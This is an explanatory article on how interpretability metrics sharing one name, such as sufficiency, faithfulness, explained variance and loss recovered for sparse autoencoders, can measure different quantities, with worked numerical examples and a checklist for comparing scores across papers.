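# Interpretability metrics that share a name but measure different quantities

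## How one metric name comes to cover several quantities

Researchers can score an explanation of an AI model's output by keeping only the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. They call the result the explanation's sufficiency. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts the published formulas into one notation. In that notation, a better explanation gets a lower number under one sufficiency formula and a higher number under another.

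Interpretability is the field that studies how AI models arrive at their outputs. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers, learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Researchers therefore build explanations afterwards, and mostly use scores to tell good explanations from bad ones. Faithfulness, for instance, is meant to measure how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A faithfulness of 0.8 in one paper and 0.6 in another shows that the first method did better only if both numbers measure the same quantity, which the shared name does not guarantee.

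### From a word to a number

Four terms from psychology and statistics help here. A *construct* is the property a researcher wants to measure, stated in words, such as reading comprehension. An *operationalization* is a concrete procedure that turns the construct into a number, such as a particular test with its passages, questions and marking rules. An *estimand* is the exact quantity, defined for a whole population, that a calculation is meant to estimate, such as the mean score that all students at one university would get on that test. If 91 of them took it, their mean score is an estimate of the estimand, and the rule that produces the estimate from the data (here, add the scores and divide by 91) is an *estimator*.

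Each step from construct to estimate involves choices, and two people who start from the same word can choose differently at an early step. In *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, Lee, Godwin and Drieghe (2024) looked at two standard tests labelled "reading comprehension". The Nelson-Denny test has people read non-fiction passages silently and on their own. The Wechsler test mixes fiction, non-fiction and single sentences, has people read some of them aloud, and has an examiner ask the questions in person. In two earlier studies of average to very skilled adult readers, the group had found correlations of only 0.21 and 0.15 between the two scores.

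They then tracked the eye movements of 91 people who read passages under lighter and heavier comprehension demands. High scorers on the Nelson-Denny kept speeding up over a block of trials, while low scorers eventually stopped getting faster. Wechsler scores did not explain similar patterns.

Noise could explain some of the low correlation, since the Wechsler subtest had low reliability, and an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything. But the standard correction for unreliability implies that noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.21 only if the reliabilities of the two tests (each between 0 and 1) multiplied to about 0.04, far worse than anyone would accept in a published test. The narrow range of skill among such readers may have lowered the correlation further. Even so, treating the two scores as interchangeable seems unwise.

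### What interpretability researchers score

Interpretability researchers test parts of a model, or statements about it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called the model's *internal activity*. In an *ablation*, a researcher replaces part of that activity with zeros, an average, or values from another input to see what changes in the output.

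A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections hypothesized to carry out a task. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers, such as one per word in a sentence, that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one output. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents the internal activity with a few active units and then reconstructs the original activity from them.

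Even a basic term like "feature" has more than one meaning. In feature attribution, a feature is a piece of the input, such as a word or a pixel, but in work on sparse autoencoders, it is one of the units inside the autoencoder.

### Jingle and jangle

In psychology, the *jingle fallacy* is the assumption that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. The *jangle fallacy* is the reverse assumption, that two measures with different names measure different things. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". Thorndike may not have been the first to describe the jingle fallacy, since Robinson, in *Can We Refrain from Jingle Fallacies for a Minuet?*, also cites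 a 1902 logic textbook by H. A. Aikins.

Personality questionnaires provide examples of both kinds. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, point to two measures labelled "orderliness", one with the item "I do unexpected things", which seems to be about spontaneity, and the other with "I can never find anything". Conversely, the item "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure both grit and conscientiousness. According to *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, a single database of psychological tests holds 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Even a single named instrument may not always measure the same quantity, because researchers drop items, alter them or add up the totals differently and keep the name.

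The jingle fallacy has received less attention than the jangle fallacy. *Beyond redundancy*, a paper on the spread of psychological constructs, attributes this to standard statistics such as factor analysis, which are good at showing that two differently named tests overlap. Another, simpler reason is probably that researchers who believe two tests are the same see little need to give both to the same people, so they never collect the data that would reveal the difference. Interpretability researchers have the same blind spot, but they can correct it more easily because their scores have formulas, which anyone can compare without running an experiment.

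Hanfstingl and colleagues recommend that a field resolve a jangle (several names for one phenomenon) by agreeing on one term, and a jingle (one name for several phenomena) by separating the phenomena. They also propose suspecting a jingle wherever studies with the same theory, method and data reach different results, but chance, a software setting or a bug can also produce different results.

### Four situations that look alike

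Two scores reported under the same metric name can disagree for at least four reasons, and a reader can't tell which from the scores alone. Fixing one of these causes does not fix the others.

One metric name can cover several quantities because researchers use it for different constructs. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use "hallucination" for text that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, is not in the input or is not in the training data. Suppose a model summarizes a news article about a town and correctly adds the town's population, which the article left out. That counts as a hallucination if the word means "not in the input", but not if it means "false". A conversion factor, a larger sample or cleaner code won't turn one hallucination rate into the other. The remedy is to give the two quantities different names and stop comparing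 the numbers.

**Different operationalizations of one construct.** The two sufficiency formulas are both meant to measure whether the marked parts of the input are enough to reproduce the model's output. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.85 when only the marked words remain, and 0.10 when a neutral filler replaces every word. The formula that Subhash and colleagues take from DeYoung and colleagues measures the distance from the full output, |0.90 − 0.85| = 0.05, so a lower score is better. The formula from Wang and colleagues measures the rise above the filler input, 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so a higher score is better. (It also averages over subsets of different sizes, which this example leaves out.) A reader who has the wrong formula in mind would mistake a good score for a bad one.

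Both scores are meant to measure the same construct, so an author can do more than rename them. An author can choose one formula and give a reason, or report both. Publishing the three underlying probabilities is better still, because readers can compute either score from them but can't compute the 0.75 from the 0.05 alone.

Different ways of averaging, like different formulas, can make one metric name cover several quantities. Olteanu and colleagues discuss recommender systems, programs that predict what a user will like, where a researcher may average over ratings or over users. Suppose one user has eight ratings and another has two. System A predicts all eight of the first user's ratings correctly and neither of the second's, while system B predicts five of the eight and both of the two. Averaging over ratings gives A 80% and B 70%, but averaging over users gives A 50% and B 81%. Olteanu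 and colleagues reasonably add that each average probably reflects a slightly different idea of "performance", so the line between this situation and the previous one depends on how precisely a researcher has stated the construct, since fewer formulas fit a more precise statement.

Metrics that share a name are sometimes different estimators of the same quantity. One such quantity is the robustness of an explanation, meaning how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. In the notation of Subhash and colleagues, *average sensitivity* is the mean of ℓ(E(f, x), E(f, x′)), where E(f, x) is the explanation of model f at input x, ℓ is a distance between explanations, and x′ is a random input near x. That mean runs over infinitely many inputs, so researchers estimate it by averaging over a sample. If one laboratory draws 20 inputs and another draws 2,000, their results will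 differ only by sampling error, and the gap tends to close as the smaller sample grows.

If two formulas would still give different results with unlimited data, they are different operationalizations, not two estimators of the same quantity. Robustness, for example, can be computed as *average sensitivity*, the mean movement of the explanation across inputs near x, or as *max sensitivity*, the largest such movement. If the explanation moves by 0.1 for 99 in every 100 nearby inputs and by 5.0 for the remaining one, the average sensitivity is 0.149 and the max sensitivity is 5.0, however much data is collected. A small sample can hide this difference, because twenty random draws miss the rare input about 82% of the time, and both calculations then return 0.1.

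The estimate of a given estimand can also depend on the software that computes it. In *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, Grieder and Steiner (2021) compared SPSS and the *psych* package for R on a procedure that has the same name in both. The procedure sorts questionnaire items into groups, or factors, that seem to share a cause. The two programs put at least one item under a different factor in 42% of 247 real data sets. Small differences in implementation caused this. For example, both programs repeat a calculation until the results change by less than 0.001, but SPSS checks the largest change in any single value, while the R package checks the change in their sum.

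When the target is fixed, estimators can be compared by how close they get to it. Grieder and Steiner did this with 216,000 simulated data sets whose true structure they knew. No combination of settings was best in every case, so they recommended the ones that did best on average. But SPSS also rescales the rows of a table before the final step, which changes both what the procedure estimates and how it estimates it. Real disagreements often mix differences in target and method like this, and each difference then needs its own remedy.

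Sometimes a coding error makes a program compute something other than the formula in the paper. *Comprehensiveness*, a companion to sufficiency, removes the marked words and keeps the rest. If a script mixes up the two sets, it will report sufficiency under the name "comprehensiveness". Suppose that in the example above, removing the marked words drops the probability to 0.20. The paper should then report a comprehensiveness of 0.70, but it will report 0.05. The author has to fix the script, rerun it and correct the record. Debating the definition of comprehensiveness would not help, and a new term would make the error look legitimate.

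One can rule out a bug by running the code on a toy model whose score is easy to work out by hand, or by rebuilding the calculation independently. Grieder and Steiner rebuilt the calculation in their own package, which reproduced the R results to at least the 14th decimal place and the SPSS results to at least the 4th. This is good evidence that the differences they had listed between the two programs accounted for the divergent results.

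### Early warnings in machine learning

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) borrowed Marvin Minsky's phrase *suitcase words* for terms that pack several meanings together. One of their examples was "interpretability", which they wrote had no agreed meaning and often referred to methods and aims with nothing in common, so papers that seemed to respond to one another could be about different concepts. Another was "generalization", which can mean doing well on new data of the same kind as the training data or doing well on a different population altogether. Anyone who confuses the two will overrate the system. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted suitcase words for uses such as naming an academic department, but objected to using them in technical arguments as though they had one definition.

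Lipton and Steinhardt argued from chosen examples. Subhash and colleagues searched the literature more systematically, starting with five years of papers from two large machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, then following citations and key terms. They rewrote the formulas they found in common symbols and sorted nearly all of them under four properties: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether an explanation is equally good for different groups of inputs). They found both jingles, where one name covers different quantities, and jangles, where different names cover the same quantity.

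"Completeness" is the clearest example of one name with two meanings. In one line of work, it measures the share of a model's above-chance accuracy on a data set that remains when a predictor sees only a set of human-readable concepts. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best predictor from the concepts is right 80% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. In another line of work, completeness is a condition on the feature attributions that explain a single output. They must add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input. If those outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, attributions that sum to 0.8 satisfy the condition.

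A single quantity can also have several names. The distance formula for sufficiency also goes by "pertinent positives", a name from a separate group of papers, and Subhash and colleagues count the two as identical. Papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property, although most of the field uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. A literature search for any one of these names will therefore return some scores that measure different quantities and miss others that measure the same one.

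The names remain in use despite this. Seven years after Lipton and Steinhardt, Olteanu and colleagues still list interpretability among the terms that lack a clear meaning. They add "mechanistic interpretability", the usual label for research on circuits and other internal parts of models. By then, that term also had several competing definitions.

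## Checking whether two scores measure the same thing, with sparse autoencoder scores as the example

Two scores with the same name can measure different quantities, so anyone comparing them has to compare how they are calculated. The first step is to write down the same six items for each paper, and the second is to use the differences to decide to what extent the scores are comparable. Sparse autoencoder scores are a good example for learning this procedure because they have short formulas and researchers have already made mistakes with them.

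### Six items to write down for each paper

Together, the six items form a score's *specification*, the full list of choices that fixes its value.

| Item | What to write down | Where it often hides |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the score describes, and on which model, layer and inputs | Table captions, appendices on data |
| Comparison | What the researchers set side by side, or what they changed in the model | Methods section, code |
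| Reference point | The value that the researchers normalize against, such as the model with a part removed | Appendices, or an older paper that they cite for the metric |
| Score | The quantity they compute, such as squared error | Appendix on metrics |
| Aggregation | The order in which they sum, divide and average | Footnotes, library code |
| Direction and scale | Whether higher is better, and which values mean "perfect" and "useless" | Table headers, axis labels |

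Few papers give all six in one place. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines one of its scores in the main text. An appendix specifies the input text, its length (128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the special tokens left out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a reconstruction score in a footnote to an appendix.

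Papers sometimes omit details needed for the comparison. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) describe one reference point as the loss "when the activation is ablated", without specifying what replaces the activation. They used the SAEBench software, so a reader has to check the SAEBench paper to learn that the replacement is zeros. The only reliable record of the aggregation method is often the code and its version number, because developers can change a formula without changing its name. Comparisons need the most detail for circuits, where ablation alone involves six choices.

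If you can't find an item anywhere, it is safest to write "unknown" and treat it as a difference until you get the answer from the code or the authors.

### Four verdicts

Two scores are *identical* if all six items match except for the one difference being compared, such as which of two autoencoders trained on the same layer is scored.

Two scores are *convertible from published parts* if some items differ but the papers include the numbers needed to recompute one score in the other's form. The easiest conversions change only direction or scale. For example, an unexplained share of 0.12 is an explained share of 88%.

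Two scores are *comparable in ranking only* when neither can be converted into the other but both would put the same candidates in the same order. Showing this requires an argument, such as that one score always rises when the other does, or data in which someone computed both. A reader can then check whether two papers agree on which method did best, but can't compare the winning margins.

Any other pair is *not comparable*, and that includes pairs with an unknown item that could change the order.

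Whether two scores measure the same thing depends on what they are used for. For example, two formulas can agree on how to rank autoencoders within one layer of a model but disagree when the ranking spans several layers.

### Explained variance

*Explained variance* is the share of the variation among activation vectors that a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions capture. Activation vectors are the lists of numbers that make up a model's internal activity. The *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU, is 1 minus the explained variance.

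Write xₙ for the nth activation vector, x̂ₙ for its reconstruction, μ for the mean of all N vectors, and ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a vector v. The *pooled* formula adds up the errors, adds up the variation and divides once:

FVU = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖xₙ − μ‖²

This is the textbook definition, extended from single numbers to vectors. The *per-sample* formula divides first and averages afterwards:

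FVU = (1/N) Σₙ ( ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² )

If an autoencoder reconstructs three one-dimensional activations, −3, −1 and 4 (mean 0), with a squared error of 1 each, the pooled fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 3 / (9 + 1 + 16) = 0.12, or 88% of the variance explained. The per-sample FVU is (1/9 + 1/1 + 1/16) / 3 = 0.39, or 61% explained. The activation nearest the mean, −1, accounts for 85% of the per-sample FVU, although all three errors are equal.

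Researchers also use at least three other versions, and the example needs a second dimension to distinguish them all. Suppose the activations are (−3, 1), (−1, 0) and (4, −1), and every reconstruction is too low by 1 in the first dimension and by 0.5 in the second.

| Version | Calculation of the unexplained share | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Total squared error over total variation | 87% |
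| Per-sample | The same ratio for each vector, then the mean | 52% |
| Per-dimension | The same ratio for each dimension, then the mean | 75% |
| Within-sample | For each vector, the variance among the entries of its error over the variance among its own entries, then the mean | 91% |
| Residual-variance | Variation of the errors around their own mean, over total variation | 100% |

The per-dimension version weights both dimensions equally, although the first has 13 times as much variation. The within-sample version, from the footnote by Grandien and colleagues, measures spread among the entries of a single vector, so it does not use the mean of the data set, and it is undefined on the one-dimensional data.

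Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the residual-variance version, which ignores any error that is the same every time, so it gives a perfect score here to reconstructions that are always wrong. Trained autoencoders usually include an adjustable offset that can remove most constant error, so in practice this version's scores should stay close to those of the pooled version.

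SAEBench and SAELens, a popular library for training and testing sparse autoencoders, both used the per-sample formula under the name "explained variance". One researcher didn't know this when he compared autoencoders with clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the centre of its group. He scored clustering with the pooled formula and took the autoencoders' scores from published SAEBench results. Clustering, which in effect uses one active unit, seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active units matched it. He withdrew the claim when he learned that the formulas differed, and posted a notice to warn others.

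Another researcher replied that the per-sample formula had to be a bug, because it does not give a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. The notice's writer had the impression that people saw the two formulas as alternative definitions.

Small denominators can badly distort the per-sample score. If the three activations are −3.9, −0.1 and 4, with squared errors of 1 as before, the pooled formula gives 90% and the per-sample formula gives −3,238%. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries and rarely lie that close to their mean, so the per-sample formula tends to give plausible numbers, which may be why it stayed in use. The two formulas would still disagree with more data, so they define different quantities. The per-sample formula was also a bug if its programmers meant to compute the share of variance that the name describes.

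SAEBench's developers came to treat their original formula for explained variance as a mistake. By July 2025, the software reported both an "explained variance" and a "legacy" version, which Gupte and colleagues describe as the earlier, incorrect formula. The person who wrote the notice expected to propose the same change for SAELens. An explained variance from either library should therefore be reported with the library's version number. Shared libraries can help standardize scores, but a mistake in a library's formula affects every paper that uses the formula.

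#### What can still be compared

When the author of the notice computed both formulas for a set of autoencoders, the two FVUs were roughly proportional, but the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. A short calculation explains both findings. If the size of the error has nothing to do with a vector's distance from the mean, then

per-sample FVU = pooled FVU × (mean of ‖xₙ − μ‖²) × (mean of 1/‖xₙ − μ‖²)

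The two factors on the right depend only on the activations, so their product is the same for every autoencoder on a given layer but changes from one layer to another. In the one-dimensional example, the product is 8.67 × 0.391 = 3.39, and multiplying the pooled FVU of 0.115 by 3.39 gives the per-sample FVU of 0.39. The product is 1 only if all the vectors are equally far from the mean.

Preprocessing can therefore decide how much the choice of formula matters. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, rescale every vector to length 1 before they compute any error, which should bring the formulas closer together. (They report the error relative to always predicting the mean, which is an FVU under the name "normalized MSE".)

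Results from Gupte and colleagues allow an independent check. They tested whether autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B still work after half the weights in the model's main components are set to zero. They scored four autoencoders at each of three sites in layer 12: the *residual stream* (the running total that each layer adds to and passes on), and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which are both added to that total.

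| Site | Current formula, original autoencoder | Legacy formula, original autoencoder | Legacy FVU ÷ current FVU, all four autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.734 | 1.94 to 2.03 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.708 | 1.43 to 1.47 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.577 | 1.15 to 1.20 |

The ratio varies little within a site but a lot between sites, as the calculation predicts. The two formulas therefore rank autoencoders at the same site in the same order, except when two scores are almost equal. Mixing the formulas across sites can reverse the ranking. For example, the legacy score for the residual stream (0.734) is lower than the current score for the attention output (0.802), which suggests that the autoencoder did better on attention. Using either formula for both sites gives the opposite order.

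Even when two scores use the same formula, readers still need to check what was scored. Gupte and colleagues trained an autoencoder from scratch on the reduced model's residual stream, and it explains slightly more variance than the original autoencoder (0.883 versus 0.867). But it uses 4,659 active units per token on average, compared with 82 for the original, and researchers train sparse autoencoders to keep that number small.

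The denominator can also make scores misleading, because it depends on how much the activations vary. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), applies the pooled formula to autoencoders with eight active units on two language models of different sizes. Explained variance is 0.807 for the smaller model and 0.961 for the larger, but squared error per token also rises, from 44 to 161. The larger model's autoencoder scores better only because its activations have 18 times as much variation.

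A few unusual tokens can have the same effect. Adding a fourth activation of 100 to −3, −1 and 4, again with a squared error of 1, raises the pooled score from 88% to 99.9%. The score can therefore depend on which special tokens a paper leaves out.

#### A full comparison of two papers

Grandien and colleagues report an FVU of 0.11 for a standard autoencoder. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports an explained variance of 0.93, which is an FVU of 0.07. Both papers cite the same earlier work by Zaigrajew and colleagues for their metrics, but writing out the specifications of the two scores shows that the lower FVU doesn't mean the second autoencoder reconstructs better.

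| Item | Grandien and colleagues | Shin and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Vectors for images from the model CLIP, with 64 active units | Vectors for Wikipedia sentences from the model E5, with 32 active units |
| Comparison | Each vector with its reconstruction | Each vector with its reconstruction |
| Reference point | Spread among the entries of each vector | Spread of the vectors around their mean |
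| Score | Variance among the entries of the error | Squared length of the error |
| Aggregation | A ratio for each vector, then the mean | Sums over all vectors, then one ratio |
| Direction and scale | Unexplained share, lower is better | Explained share, higher is better |

Only the last difference can be removed by a simple conversion. Grandien and colleagues centred and normalized their vectors first, which may bring the within-sample and pooled formulas close together, but measuring how close requires running both. Even then, the scores would not be comparable, because one paper is about images and the other is about sentences.

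### Loss recovered

A reconstruction can capture most of the variance and still lose information the model uses, so researchers also run the language model on some text with the activations at one site replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions. They then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, usually as the increase in *cross-entropy loss*.

A raw increase in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers compare it with the increase that follows from some more drastic replacement. Write L_orig for the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE for the loss with reconstructions, and L_ref for the loss at the reference point. Then

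loss recovered = (L_ref − L_SAE) / (L_ref − L_orig)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as the reference replacement scores 0%.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) write the score as 1 − (L_SAE − L_orig) / (L_ref − L_orig). Karvonen and colleagues write it as (L_SAE − L_ref) / (L_orig − L_ref). The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, and both groups get L_ref by setting the activations to zero. If the model, site and text also match, the scores are identical.

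Chaudhry and colleagues use the same formula but change the reference point, replacing the activations with their mean over the batch of text instead of with zeros. Zeros can push a model into a state unlike any in normal use, which inflates the apparent damage. The mean keeps whatever the activations have in common, so it usually does less damage and is a harder baseline to beat. However, this reference point varies somewhat with the batch.

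*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* leaves out ablation and divides the increase in loss by the model's own loss. The score is 1 − (L_SAE − L_orig) / L_orig, so 0 means the loss has doubled. The log includes a warning not to compare these values with ordinary loss recovered without converting them first.

#### Converting with the raw losses

Gupte and colleagues publish all three losses, so anyone can recompute their scores against another reference point. These are the results for two of the original autoencoders:

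| | Residual stream | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the untouched model | 3.125 | 3.124 |
| Loss with reconstructions | 3.234 | 3.129 |
| Loss with zeros | 12.438 | 3.166 |
| Score against zeros (published) | 98.8% | 86.2% |
| Score against the model's own loss (converted) | 96.5% | 99.8% |

For the residual stream, the conversion gives 1 − (3.234 − 3.125) / 3.125 = 96.5%, which reverses the order of the two sites. The residual stream autoencoder looks far better when compared with zero ablation, but it raises the loss by 0.109, while the attention autoencoder raises it by only about 0.005.

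The reversal happens because zeroing one site removes much more than zeroing the other. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything that earlier layers have computed and raises the loss by 9.3, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Zeroing one attention output removes a single contribution and raises the loss by 0.04.

To convert to a mean baseline, a reader also needs the loss under mean ablation. If that loss were 7.125 for the residual stream, the same autoencoder would score 1 − 0.109 / 4.000 = 97.3%. If a paper gives the score and both reference losses but not L_SAE, the reader can multiply the unrecovered share by the old gap (L_ref − L_orig) and divide by the new one to get the new unrecovered share.

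Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced activations in GPT-4's residual stream with a 16-million-unit autoencoder's reconstructions of them. This recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both numbers can be right, because 1.8% of a very large gap is still a lot. In Gemma-2-2B, where the gap is 9.3, an autoencoder that scored 98.2% would raise the loss by 0.17.

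Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure, which gives a better sense of what the autoencoder misses. But it is harder to reproduce because it requires the curve of loss against compute for models of the same kind. Calculating the 10% from the 98.2% requires both that curve and the raw losses.

When the raw losses are missing, the ranking may still be usable. For a given model, site and text, L_orig and L_ref are constants, so a lower L_SAE always means a higher score. Scores based on zero ablation, mean ablation or division by the model's own loss must therefore rank the autoencoders in the same order, provided that each baseline has a higher loss than the untouched model. Across sites or models, the constants change, so the orders can differ, as the two columns of the table show.

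Raw losses also show problems that can't be seen in a normalized score. For the attention output, two of the other autoencoders that Gupte and colleagues tested score 1.000 and a third scores 0.667. The losses behind these scores all appear to be multiples of 1/64, probably because the software stored them at low precision. The untouched model's loss and the loss with zeros differ by only three such steps, so an autoencoder whose loss falls within that range can score only 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. A second score from the same runs, which measures changes in the model's full set of predicted probabilities, is 0.821 and 0.824 for the first two autoencoders and 0.775 for the third.

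In the feed-forward results, the untouched model's loss is 5.056 in the column for the original autoencoder and 3.125 in the columns for the other three. This loss should not depend on which autoencoder is being tested, so the original autoencoder's column must come from a different model or different text. Its loss recovered of 0.848 is therefore not comparable with the 0.667 for each of the other three.

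## Comparing faithfulness scores of feature attributions

Researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction with the original activations, but they have no such reference for a feature attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, if a model detects pneumonia from a label that one hospital's scanner prints on its X-rays, an explanation that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful, because the model relied on the label.

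Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so most tests change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. (Tests for circuits and for written reasoning work differently.) Jacovi and Goldberg found that papers often invented their own tests, based on inconsistent definitions. Many of these tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report but don't endorse.

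### Three metrics that can rank explanations differently

Here, s(x) is the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it predicts on input x, and R is the set of features that the explanation marks as important. For an attribution φ, R is usually the few highest-ranked features.

| Metric | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R kept) | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(R removed) | Higher |
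| Infidelity | Mean of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random perturbations I | Lower |

In the infidelity formula, φ·I is the change in score that the attribution predicts for a perturbation, and the term in square brackets is the actual change.

An example model takes three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0.6·max(x₁, x₃) + 0.4·x₂. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Removing a feature means setting that feature to 0.

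| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {x₂} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

So {x₁} is the better explanation by sufficiency and {x₂} by comprehensiveness. The two metrics disagree because x₁ and x₃ are redundant, which means their effects on the output aren't independent. Either one alone contributes 0.6, but removing only one of them doesn't lower the output.

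Changing the perturbations can reverse how infidelity ranks two attributions. Suppose attribution A is (0, 0.4, 0) and attribution B is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which splits the 0.6 between x₁ and x₃. If every perturbation removes one feature, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0. A predicts them exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while B's is 0.06. If every perturbation removes two features, A wrongly predicts no change when x₁ and x₃ are removed together, so its infidelity is 0.12, while B's is still 0.06. Anyone comparing infidelities therefore needs to know how each paper drew its perturbations.

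Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if there is at least one model score, one input and one pair of explanations that the metrics put in opposite orders. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing, using a single four-feature model and three attributions:

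| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on exactly one metric. The model isn't especially perverse, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

A single reversal is enough to prove that two metrics are not rank-equivalent, so the proof doesn't establish how often reversals happen in practice. It does rule out a general argument for the verdict "comparable in ranking only", so only data can justify that verdict for these metrics.

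The data show moderate agreement at best between faithfulness metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a new metric with established ones by ranking four explanation methods in each of 1,040 combinations of data set, model and data split. The new metric's average rank correlation was 0.45 with one established faithfulness metric and 0.43 with infidelity. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark on images, found that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike. Agreement among such metrics may therefore add little evidence beyond the result of any one of them.

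### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs the researcher compares with the original, the *assessment* is what counts as a good response from the model, and the *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. For infidelity, the comparisons are the perturbed inputs, the assessment is the negative squared error of the predicted change, and the aggregation is the mean.

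Of the six items in the specification, their comparisons cover the comparison and the reference point, and their assessment covers the score and its direction. They hold the object fixed because their framework compares explanations of the same model output, so anyone comparing scores across models has to check the object separately.

They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sort them into three families:

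| Family | What the test requires | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the marked features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The marked features keep the score high, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

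*Faithfulness correlation* removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in the model's score with the sum of the removed features' attributions. PGI and PGU, the *prediction gap* on important and unimportant features, measure how much perturbing those features changes the model's output. Insertion restores features to a blurred image, highest-ranked first, and measures how fast the model's score recovers.

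PGI and comprehensiveness belong to the same family of metrics, but PGI uses the absolute change in the output, while comprehensiveness keeps the sign. If perturbing the marked features lowers the output by 0.2 half the time and raises it by 0.2 the other half, the average signed change is 0 and the average absolute change is 0.2.

The same attributions can also score differently on size and sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for 116 sparse autoencoder features by changing those features inside the model. SHAP, a popular attribution method, scores 0.256 on "importance faithfulness" and −0.054 on "directional faithfulness". A reader given only one of these scores, labeled "faithfulness", would not know that the other is so different.

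### One name, several settings

Many papers report sufficiency and comprehensiveness averaged over several sizes of R. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced these averaged versions, used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their attention layers removed, uses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. The average share of tokens is 17% in the original version and 30% in the newer one. Removing more tokens usually does more damage to the prediction, so the same explanation will tend to get a higher comprehensiveness score with the newer version.

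Sufficiency scores can even differ in whether higher or lower is better. Lower is better for ordinary sufficiency, but *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses a *normalized sufficiency* for which higher is better. In the earlier example (0.90 on the full input, 0.85 with only the marked words, 0.10 with filler), ordinary sufficiency is 0.05, which indicates a good explanation. If the filler is used as the paper's blank input, normalized sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.94, which also indicates a good explanation.

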